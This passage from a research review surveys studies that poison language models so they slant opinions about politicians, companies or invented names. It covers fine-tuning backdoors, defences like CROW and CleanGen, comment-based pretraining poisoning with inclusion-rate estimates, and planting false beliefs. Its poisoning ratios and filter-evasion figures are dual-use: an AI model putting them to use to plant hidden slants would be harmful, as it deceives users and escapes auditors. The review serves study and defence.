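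This result is puzzling because the ordinary examples were about other subjects and so didn't contradict the hostile answers about OpenAI. They should have confined the slant to OpenAI without weakening it, as ordinary examples apparently did when Yan and colleagues got a clear slant from 26 hostile examples in a set of 52,000. The choice of Llama-2-chat can't explain the difference either, because Virtual Prompt Injection slanted the same model at a ratio of 5 per cent.

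The way Das and colleagues write the penalty for plain fine-tuning offers part of an answer. It is

L(slanted) + λL(ordinary),

where each L is an average over its own set of examples and λ is 1. By this formula, the ordinary answers count for as much at a ratio of 5 per cent as at 50, and they drop out only at 100. Scores should then stay flat and change suddenly at the end, as they did. But the formula gives the slanted answers half of the total weight at the lower ratios, and it doesn't explain why that was too little to produce a slant. The mildness of Llama 2's own hostile answers may be the other part. A weak signal could be enough to move a model when nothing else is in the data, and too weak to survive next to ordinary answers in the model's usual even tone. A test at 75 or 90 per cent would show whether the slant grows gradually or depends on removing the last ordinary examples.

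Training only on hostile answers about OpenAI is the closest this experiment comes to training on a biased corpus, because all the text takes one side and no example teaches the model to behave normally on other topics. Chen and colleagues found that one-sided training on immigration can change a model's answers about guns, so hostility to OpenAI might well have spread to other companies or to technology in general. The published scores don't show whether it did, because they cover only the intended target.

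The results for trigger words at 100 per cent are also hard to interpret, because the training data contains no ordinary examples. The Composite Backdoor Attack had its best average there, 0.33. But if every training request contains the trigger words and every answer is hostile, nothing in the data teaches the model to be hostile only when those words appear. It may have become hostile to the target with or without them.

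### Why praise hardly changed the score

The experiments on favourable slants appear to have failed. The best models scored 0.10, only 0.03 below the untouched model, and most scored between 0.11 and 0.15. The judge rated some models more negative than the untouched one, including a model trained with DPO to praise Biden at a ratio of 50 per cent, which scored 0.22.

Yan and colleagues explained a similar gap by saying that an already positive model has little room to become more positive. Das and colleagues accept this explanation but add that favourable slants may also be harder to learn. As evidence, they measured the probability that the unmodified Llama 2 assigned to the two kinds of training answer.

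They measure perplexity and the margin. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had been choosing among five equally likely ones. The margin is the log-probability of the negative answer minus that of the positive answer to the same request.

| Target | Perplexity of positive answers | Perplexity of negative answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
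| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 9.77 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 18.89 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 21.52 |

For Biden, each token of a negative answer was about 1.34 times as probable as a token of a positive one. Over a 64-token answer, this compounds to a factor of about 160 million, matching the margin in the table. Das and colleagues infer that the model's prior training made it favor the negative answers, so the same amount of fine-tuning shifts it further in that direction.

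The order of the targets gives this some support. OpenAI has the largest margin and abortion the smallest, and with the shorter training answers, Virtual Prompt Injection produced its strongest hostile slant on OpenAI and its weakest on abortion. But three targets are very few to base a pattern on, and this one disappeared with the longer answers.

The inference also has a problem. If Llama 2 were more likely to criticise Biden than to praise him, its ordinary answers should have been critical, but their score of 0.13 shows that they weren't. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, so a criticism in plain, familiar phrases can have a lower perplexity than elaborate praise, even if the model would rarely criticise him. A high perplexity also doesn't have to mean a weak effect, because a less probable answer carries a larger penalty in training, which gives the program more to correct.

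The original Alpaca that Yan and colleagues used was positive in only about a third of its answers on abortion, so this topic allows a direct test of whether a lack of room for gains matters. The next table shows each gain in their experiments as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Target | Share of the possible gain in positive answers (%) | Share of the possible gain in negative answers (%) |
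|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 60.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 83.3 | 70.2 |
| Abortion | 58.1 | 24.4 |

By this measure, praise was easier to train than hostility for all three targets. The praise figures for Biden and OpenAI are less reliable, because each is based on about 35 answers that were not already positive, compared with 129 for abortion.

The grading scale used by Das and colleagues probably hid much of the effect of favourable training. It defines 0 as "no negativity", which covers supportive answers and would also cover neutral ones. A list of Biden's offices and dates could therefore get the same grade as an answer that calls him a great president. The instructions also don't name the target, so the judge grades the negativity of the whole text. Warm praise of OpenAI could get a worse grade for mentioning the dangers of AI. Yan and colleagues instead asked their judge for the sentiment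 towards the target and counted positive, neutral and negative answers separately, which is a better way to measure the effect of favourable training.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that a single model used as judge may have biases, such as a preference for long answers, and they recommend checking its scores against human ratings. Hostile training raised negativity in their experiments, but the results are weak evidence that a manipulator can't make a model more flattering. The evidence is weaker still for a newcomer like Tarrow, whom a model doesn't already praise.

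### Removing a slant nobody has found

Someone who downloads a model may suspect a slant without knowing its target. Questioning the model is unlikely to help much. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a slant limited to one politician and narrow circumstances is hard to detect unless the auditor knows whom it favours, and that detection is unreliable even then. Das and colleagues tested two removal methods that don't require finding the slant first.

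One of them, CROW, repairs the model itself. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that the list of numbers representing each token changes smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary input, but changes abruptly when a backdoored model meets its trigger. They measure the roughness as

C = the average of 1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁),

taken over all tokens and layers, where hₗ is the list at layer l. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so C is close to 0 for a smooth model.

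CROW has no access to the trigger, so it imitates one by nudging the numbers that represent a clean example in whichever direction increases C. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce the usual text-prediction penalty plus a multiple of the roughness that the nudge caused. A model trained to damp such disturbances should also damp the one that a real trigger causes. The procedure needs 100 clean examples and took 2.2 minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

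In its developers' tests, CROW reduced the success rate of one sentiment backdoor in that model from 65 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples reduced it to 21.7 per cent, so clean training alone accounts for much of the reduction. Poisoning fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples had been enough to plant the backdoor.

The other method, CleanGen, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its text as it writes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a second model, the reference, alongside the suspect one. For each token that the suspect model chooses, they calculate

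s = (probability under the suspect model) / (probability under the reference model).

If s is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one generated by the reference model. For example, if a suspect model continues "Biden's health care plan is" with "disastrous" at a probability of 0.4, and the reference model gives that word a probability of 0.01, s is 40 and CleanGen replaces the word. It checks four tokens at once to save time. In answers to ordinary requests, it replaced fewer than 5 per cent of the tokens.

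Li and colleagues tried this on the poisoned Alpaca models that Yan and colleagues built. The success rate of the sentiment attack fell from 35 to 2 per cent, while the model's helpfulness score hardly changed. Generating each token took about 1.5 times as long.

### How the two methods performed against stronger slants

Das and colleagues applied both methods to all their models. The table shows average results for the hostile models trained on the shorter answers. For comparison, the untouched Llama 2 scored 0.13 for negativity and 46 per cent on MMLU.

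| Method that created the slant | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW (%) | MMLU after CleanGen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40 | 46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38 | 45 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40 | 46 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32 | 47 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29 | 46 |

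CROW failed against Virtual Prompt Injection, the strongest of the five attacks. It reduced the slant in most of the models trained to oppose abortion, but it made several of the others more negative. In one model trained entirely on the longer answers about Biden, negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

The high poisoning ratios can't be the only reason, since at 5 per cent CROW still left a score of 0.40 for both Biden and OpenAI. Min and colleagues suppose that a backdoor comes from overfitting to a small set of poisoned examples, which makes the trigger stand out inside the model. Varied, fluent answers about a broad subject may make it stand out less. Yet CROW completely removed another broad slant, from the model trained by plain fine-tuning only on hostile answers about OpenAI, lowering its score from 0.58 to 0.10. The settings may also have mattered, since Min and colleagues warn that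 the weight on roughness needs careful tuning, and Das and colleagues used the published configuration.

Where CROW did work, it also lowered MMLU scores. The models from plain fine-tuning fell to 32 per cent. Since random guessing would score 25, they lost about two-thirds of the untouched model's advantage over chance. Some of this loss may come from CROW itself rather than the slant, because the untouched model never went through CROW. The larger Llama 2 lost 8 to 10 points from a starting score of 52.

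CROW also made some of the favourable models hostile. One model, trained with DPO to speak well of abortion, went from 0.15 to 0.36, which Das and colleagues call over-correction. After treatment it scored 26 per cent on MMLU, barely above chance, so the damage to its general ability may have been more serious than any change in its slant.

CleanGen brought the average for every method back to between 0.13 and 0.14 with almost no loss on MMLU. Its main drawback is that it needs two models in memory at once, which Das and colleagues count as doubling the compute.

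These conditions were close to ideal for CleanGen, however, because the reference model was the unmodified Llama 2 from which the researchers had made the slanted models. A user who had that model could run it instead, unless they wanted some other skill that the slanted version had. Li and colleagues show that a different reference model can work, even one with its own backdoor, as long as the same attacker didn't poison both models.

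The threshold can also miss a mild slant. If training raises the probability of "controversial" from 0.05 to 0.5, the ratio is only 10 and the word stays. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch it, and Li and colleagues found that their models remained just as helpful at that setting. No threshold would help if both models had learned the slant from the same web pages, because they would give the slanted words similar probabilities and the ratio would stay near 1.

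## Slanted claims planted in web text

Anyone can publish a web page, so Ines Tarrow's supporter could post praise of her and hope a developer's crawler collects it for pretraining. Larger operations may already be trying this. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by disinformation researchers, found text from a pro-Kremlin website network in Common Crawl, the source of most of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

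To slant a model's outputs, text planted on the web has to get through the developer's filters, and the model has to learn the slant and keep it through instruction tuning.

### Brand preferences and backdoors in one experiment

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining data and then check which effects remained in the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of mostly web text. Poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of those tokens, or 100 million. They then trained each model on clean data with instruction tuning and DPO.

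The researchers tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three were backdoors with a trigger phrase: one made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat the text it was given, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack used short dialogues with no trigger, in which a user compares two things and the assistant always prefers the same one. Fifty of the comparisons were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, with the favoured product chosen at random. The other fifty were factual, and the planted answer was always false, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

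GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison, 40 for training and 10 for testing. A test question counted as a success when the model gave the answer favouring the planted side a higher probability than the opposite answer. After all the later training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, a 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas is slightly smaller and made up an area for each state. Model size had no clear effect on this attack.

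The gibberish backdoor was much stronger. Some models answered every prompt containing the trigger with gibberish but otherwise wrote as fluently as a clean model. The backdoor that made models repeat text also survived. The one for harmful requests had no measurable effect on the chatbots' safety.

Zhang and colleagues are often cited for a much lower poisoning ratio, 0.001 per cent, but that figure applies only to an attack that makes the model output gibberish. Because pretraining is expensive, they tested lower ratios only for this attack, their most potent, and did not test how little poisoned text is needed to create a brand preference.

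In Olmo 3's pretraining data, 0.1 per cent would be 5.9 billion tokens, about two and a half times what Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contribute. Zhang and colleagues considered poisoning that share practical because an earlier study had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3 per cent of the data for the first OLMo model. Multiplying the two gives nearly 0.3 per cent, but the same calculation for Olmo 3 gives about 0.003 per cent.

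The planted text was repetitive too. A hundred comparisons with 40 training questions each make only 4,000 short dialogues, so each dialogue must have appeared hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, but the experiment did not include that step.

### From a comment to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues asked whether planted text would reach the training data at all. They estimated the probability that a comment on a randomly chosen page would end up in a pretraining corpus:

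P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

Each factor after the first applies only to the pages that got through the step before it.

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl collection of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with test text averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real websites. They then ran the pages through the software that developers use to separate readable text from menus and other clutter, which kept the test text in 71.9 per cent of cases.

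The last factor is the smallest. Graf and colleagues used the filters from Olmo 3's published data pipeline. General rules about length, symbols and repetition let 28.8 per cent of the pages through. A language filter kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of what remained. Multiplied together, these give 5.5 per cent. The whole chain is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

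or 0.13 per cent, about one page in 750.

Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Olmo 3's data collection. Comments are a larger opening than Wikipedia, the source earlier researchers worried about, but the comparison overstates the attacker's reach in two ways. Planted comments would outnumber Wikipedia articles only if an attacker had commented on every page that has comments. A planted comment is also just a few dozen words on someone else's page, while a Wikipedia article is a whole document.

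The first factor is probably too high as well, because a page that shows comments may not accept them from everyone. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, let people post without an account. If only those pages counted, with everything else unchanged, the result would be 0.03 per cent, less than half of Wikipedia's share. An attacker could register on some of the other sites, so the true figure may lie in between. The researchers acknowledge that websites may also block automated posts in ways that cannot be seen in a saved page.

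Other developers' filters would give different results. The pipeline keeps only English, so its language filter alone removed about 60 per cent of the pages that reached it. A developer who wants many languages would keep more of those pages. Graf and colleagues also warn that a language with little text online is easier to saturate.

A company can't slant a model by buying ordinary banner space, because the advertisements load separately after the page itself and don't end up in the crawled text. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots in the same crawl and found no text advertisements.

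### What was left after instruction tuning

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues used three of the brand pairs from the earlier experiment: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the first company, planted 40 in the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter, then instruction-tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

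The table uses the score that compares a passage with a copy in which the names are swapped, so a model without a preference scores about 50 per cent. It shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score of a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs. The percentages in the headings are poisoning ratios.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
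|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The largest model's preference rose by 11 to 19 points before instruction tuning, but only 2 to 3 points of that increase remained afterwards. At the highest poisoning ratio, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model and about 14 per cent in the largest.

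Even those 2 to 3 points are uncertain. The paper gives no margin of error, and planting a hundred times as much text raised the effect left in the largest model after tuning only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. In these runs the planted text was formatted as a conversation with labelled speakers, which a developer could easily spot. Without the labels, the text was about as effective before tuning, but the two largest models showed almost no effect afterwards (0.1 and −0.3 points).

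This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that brand preferences survive in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues even planted more text per brand, since each of their models had only one pair to learn, while Zhang and colleagues spread their budget over many. The two teams also used different instruction-tuning data and scored preference differently, and only Zhang and colleagues added DPO. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has yet put the same poisoned model through both procedures.

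A slant from pretraining can survive later training if enough text supports it. *Alignment Pretraining* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on millions of invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. Before later training, the resulting model chose the harmful option in 9 per cent of test questions, compared with 45 per cent for an ordinary model. After instruction tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 9 and 34 per cent. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the harmful share to 51 per cent at first, but after the later training that model chose the harmful option less often than the ordinary one. A possible reason is that later training also rewards good behaviour, so it reinforces the first slant and works against the second. It would not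 reinforce a slant about a company such as Boeing in this way.

The order of training may matter too. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on scripted news from Chinese state media. According to the project's results page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, after training on 6,400 documents the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions than the original did in about 80 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no change. General web text had a smaller effect in the same direction. The chosen documents made up the whole of the extra training stage, which an outsider can't arrange because the developer mixes planted pages with other text.

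### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the most often quoted result about planted web text, which is far more alarming. The researchers used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to plant the gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all. The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data.

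A hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. The same held for a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and for backdoors planted during fine-tuning, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

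Graf and colleagues use 250 poisoned pages to estimate the work involved. At an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into a corpus. But the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. Matching that total would take about 8,400 comments, which means trying more than six million pages. Neither team tested whether 250 texts as short as a comment would be enough.

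At the lowest poisoning ratio, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Those tokens shifted its brand preference by 11 points, and 2 of those points remained after instruction tuning.

The two results are compatible, partly because they concern different stages of training. Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before any instruction tuning and leave open whether it would survive. In a smaller test, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. However, the gibberish backdoor in the 2024 experiment survived instruction tuning and DPO, at ratios where a brand preference would probably have vanished. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, likewise found that a trigger planted in pretraining survived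 later training on clean data and grew stronger with model size, the opposite of what happened to the brand preference.

The likely reason is competition from other text. This is an inference, since none of these teams tested it. Suppose a corpus contains n planted texts that prefer Boeing to Airbus and m other texts that compare the two, half of them on each side. A model that simply reproduced these proportions would prefer Boeing with probability

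(n + m/2) / (n + m).

With 250 planted texts and 10,000 others, the formula gives 51.2 per cent. If the corpus doubles but the number of planted texts stays the same, the figure falls to 50.6 per cent. For a rare phrase followed by gibberish, m is zero because no other text shows what should follow the phrase, so the formula gives 100 per cent however large the corpus is.

Instruction tuning may widen the gap. It trains a model to answer requests for comparisons in an even tone, and that habit could carry over to brands that no tuning example mentions. But no example contains the rare phrase, so tuning doesn't train the model to respond to it differently.

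Experiments on facts lend the idea some support. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), models fine-tuned on two conflicting versions of a fact gave each a probability of 0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for a fact with no conflicting version. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, adding ordinary answers about Joe Biden to the data also removed most of the effect of the hostile ones.

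Other evidence fits less well. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of continued pretraining on false statements, found larger shifts for concrete, frequently mentioned facts than for specialised ones, although there should have been more correct text about the frequently mentioned facts. The medical centre NYU Langone describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which misinformation in 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. That misinformation used no trigger, and the training data presumably also included plenty of correct medical text that contradicted it.

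Graf and colleagues' own figures also fit poorly with the competition explanation. Their model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at a ratio of 0.01 per cent, and the one with 709 million on about 284,000 at 0.001 per cent. If competing text grows with the corpus, the larger model should have shifted much less, but it shifted by 11.1 points and the smaller one by 9.5. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have made up the difference. Competition also doesn't explain why raising the ratio from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent barely moved the largest model any further. With only 40 texts per brand pair, repeated thousands of times, that model may have memorised the sentences without learning a general preference from them.

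A cleaner test would plant the same preference in several corpora that differ only in how much text they contain about the two brands. The corpus with the least such text would be closest to Tarrow's case.

### Countermeasures in web data

Current filters mostly evaluate a page as a whole, so a planted comment passes or fails with the article above it. Graf and colleagues found that replacing a page's original comments with test text did not significantly change its chances of passing. They propose three changes to how developers prepare web data but tested none of them.

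One option is for the extraction software to treat comments separately from the main text, either dropping them or filtering them more strictly. Dropping them is simple and would close this route, but it would also discard a great deal of genuine discussion.

Developers could also track where text came from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would leave most comments unaffected, since roughly three-quarters of the pages with comments in the larger count didn't appear to allow such posts. It would not stop an attacker who is willing to register.

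The remaining proposal is to compare crawls. Common Crawl revisits many pages, so a developer can see which comments appeared between visits and mark them as higher risk. Honest readers also add comments between visits, so a new comment is weak evidence of planting. A burst of similar praise for one company across thousands of unrelated sites would be much stronger evidence, but finding it requires comparing pages with one another as well as with their earlier versions.

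Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and moderating repetitive comments. Many already have their own reasons to fight spam.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. This removes the gibberish attack far more often than it removes slanted claims, because a rewrite that preserves a page's meaning also preserves its opinions. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase poisoned pages, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2 per cent of them, while claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent.

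None of the measures aimed at comments cover people who publish slanted claims as the main text of their own websites. A record of where text came from could still help if the developer can tell which sites belong to the same operation.

Developers also need to measure how much planted text it takes to affect a model trained with their full process, because academic experiments use a fraction of the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to large training runs at several poisoning ratios, then check which ones remain in the finished model. The experiments on brands suggest adding a few harmless preferences too, because testing triggers alone could give developers a badly wrong estimate of how long a planted opinion lasts.

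## Names with little or no text behind them

Planted text probably has to compete with everything else in a model's training data about its subject, and for Ines Tarrow, the invented council candidate, there is almost nothing else. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argued that model spinning can reach targets that a biased corpus cannot, and gave emerging politicians and new products as examples. One could easily infer from this that newcomers are especially exposed.

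That idea could mean that a slant for an unknown name is possible at all, takes less effort than one for a famous name, or is harder to notice. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a slant for Tarrow could be hard to notice without being easy to build.

### Popular, rare and invented names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested whether the choice of name matters by spinning 15 summarizers towards positive sentiment, each with a different trigger. They picked three capitalised words and three capitalised word pairs at random from the 500 most common of each in their BBC articles, then three more of each from those that occur between 10 and 100 times. The last three triggers were joke names of people who don't exist.

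The table shows how many percentage points each trigger added to the share of positive summaries, which was 41.2 per cent for the original model.

| Type of name | Rise for each name | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Popular word | Twitter 28.3, Mercedes 28.9, Michael 28.5 | 28.6 |
| Popular pair | Crystal Palace 10.4, Prime Minister 10.7, United Nations 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Rare word | Studebaker 9.0, Minsky 11.3, Mozilla 29.5 | 16.6 |
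| Rare pair | Bale Group 27.5, Westminster Bank 10.8, David Attenborough 8.4 | 15.6 |
| Invented name | Mark De Man 26.8, Marsha Mellow 27.9, Sal Manilla 21.6 | 25.4 |

Invented names clearly work, so an attacker can build a slant for a name even if nothing has been written about it. Invented names don't work better than famous ones, since the popular single words had a slightly higher average.

The other differences between the groups mean little. The 15 results fall into two clusters, seven between 8.4 and 11.3 points and eight between 21.6 and 29.5. With only three names in a group, moving one name from one cluster to the other changes the group's average by about 6 points. Familiarity can't explain the clusters, because Twitter and Marsha Mellow are in the same one. The strong slants also reduced accuracy more, by 1.5 to 2.4 points of ROUGE-1, while the weak ones typically reduced it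 by less than 1. The algorithm that balances accuracy against slant may have reached a different balance in different runs.

"Rare" here means rare in the BBC articles. David Attenborough and Mozilla are well known, and their names almost certainly appeared in the summarizer's pretraining data. Only the three invented names resemble Tarrow's, and even those may have had some associations for the model, since at least two are puns, on marshmallow and salmonella.

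The researchers substituted each name for somebody else's in existing articles, so by the end of training, the model had been trained on many news stories about Marsha Mellow. The attack works for little-known names because it creates the text they lack. The attacker still needs the same news archive, classifier and control over training for Marsha Mellow as for Twitter.

The test articles also had the name swapped in. In ordinary use, a summarizer receives real articles, and few people write about a newcomer. A summarizer spun for Tarrow would therefore have little effect until the local paper began covering her.

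### Claims that nothing contradicts

If slanting a model's outputs about new or rare names takes less effort, the model should need fewer examples to learn something about them. The spinning test didn't vary the number of examples, so the best evidence comes from researchers who teach models false facts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a large Meta model. For each claim, another model wrote up to 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated the claim as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on them. They grouped the claims by how strongly they conflict with what the model had already learned:

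- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Nothing in the training data contradicts these.
- False versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

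The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long. The models usually began to answer in line with a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At 10,000, they accepted most of the false events and subtle errors when asked directly, but acceptance of the blatant errors kept rising with more text. Blatant errors also needed more varied text. When the researchers kept the amount of training constant but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, acceptance of one blatant error fell from 80 to 50 per cent, while acceptance of the more plausible claims did not fall.

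The original model's probabilities predicted which false claims it would adopt through training. Before training, the researchers gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. This probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their measures.

Planted claims were also less robust when they contradicted established knowledge. The researchers told the trained models that someone had just taught them something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against each claim for four turns. The models maintained most claims in both tests but often abandoned the blatantly false ones. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

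In another test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a smaller Llama model's internal activity to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed every claim about events after the training data ends, and three of the five false versions of earlier events.

These results suggest that a claim about Tarrow's past would take fewer documents to instill and would hold up better than a claim that contradicts thousands of pages about Joe Biden. The training worked equally well whether the documents attributed claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular, so Tarrow's supporter wouldn't need a well-known endorser.

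But the uncontradicted claims were new information about familiar subjects, such as Indonesia and BRICS, so the model already had plenty to connect them to. Many of the false claims were also plausible from the start, because they denied that surprising real events had happened. The model therefore often chose the false version even before the training, which leaves less for the training to explain. All the claims were also factual, whereas a slant consists largely of value judgements, which Slocum and colleagues say remain untested.

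Teaching a model a warm tone may take much less training data than teaching it a fact. Yan and colleagues changed a quarter of a small model's answers about Biden with only 26 hostile examples, though they trained it on requests and answers instead of documents.

### When the old answer comes back

A new claim about a famous subject has to replace an answer the model already has, and the old answer sometimes returns. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) used LoRA fine-tuning to replace facts in Qwen-3-4B. On reworded questions, the model still gave the outdated answer between 3.6 and 9.8 per cent of the time, depending on the test set. After a series of updates, old knowledge returned in 17.1 per cent of cases for Qwen-3-4B and 11.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

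A model has no earlier answer about Tarrow to revert to, so her supporter has an advantage over anyone trying to change what a model writes about Biden. The advantage is modest, because the new answer usually persisted even when the model had an earlier one.

Experiments on forgetting may also exaggerate how quickly a claim about a newcomer would fade. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) used invented facts chosen to conflict with existing knowledge, and the original model answered only 4 per cent of the test questions correctly. The paper warns that fine-tuning affects such facts differently from familiar ones. It also reports that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed the model's weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. A supporter who kept repeating the same two facts about Tarrow might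 therefore make the model forget more of its other knowledge than one who wrote more varied text.

### What an unknown name lacks

When a model has seen little or no text about a name, it has few facts to support or contradict what it says about that name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's internal state when it reads real and invented names. When the model read "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the", its state contained specific facts, and it continued with the Tesla coil. For the invented name Ludvig von Vogelkirche, the state contained only fragments of the name, but the model still credited him with the "first practical electric motor".

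Several experiments suggest that this lack of existing knowledge makes learning harder. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) taught a model the codes that biologists and doctors use for standard terms. For medical terms, the model's latent knowledge of a code before training best predicted whether it would learn that code. Neither latent knowledge nor a term's popularity predicted which gene-related codes it would forget, but that result comes from only 43 codes that the model knew before training.

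*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that in the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on people absent from its pretraining data, a model lost much of its knowledge of the people it had already learned about and learned almost nothing about the new ones. It did learn about the new people with longer training, and mixing in text about the old ones repaired some of the damage. Fine-tuning on people it already knew caused no such loss. The damage grew with the number of new people, so adding one council candidate might do very little damage.

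Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, compared 100 people and places, some mentioned frequently and others rarely. They continued training three models on 9,171 recently updated Wikipedia pages about them. After each pass through the data, they asked each model ten questions about each person or place, and counted it as learned if the model's average score reached 60 per cent.

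By that standard, the models repeatedly learned and forgot the frequently mentioned names and hardly learned the rare ones. Several names were never learned by any model. The researchers concluded that prior exposure strongly determines what a model can learn.

Their average scores support a weaker conclusion. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained at its best stage of training, and how many the original model gained when the researchers instead gave it the correct page with the question.

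| Model | Frequent names, after training | Rare names, after training | Frequent names, page supplied | Rare names, page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 7 | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 11 | 24 | 36 |

Training helped about as much with rare names as with frequent ones. The rare names started 16 points lower in every model, so fewer of them reached 60 per cent. The experiment shows that models end up knowing less about obscure people, but it is weaker evidence that they learn less from the same training.

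It also doesn't test what a determined attacker could do. The Wikipedia pages presumably mention the rare names less often, so those names had less new text as well as less old text. A supporter could use a language model to write thousands of documents about Tarrow alone.

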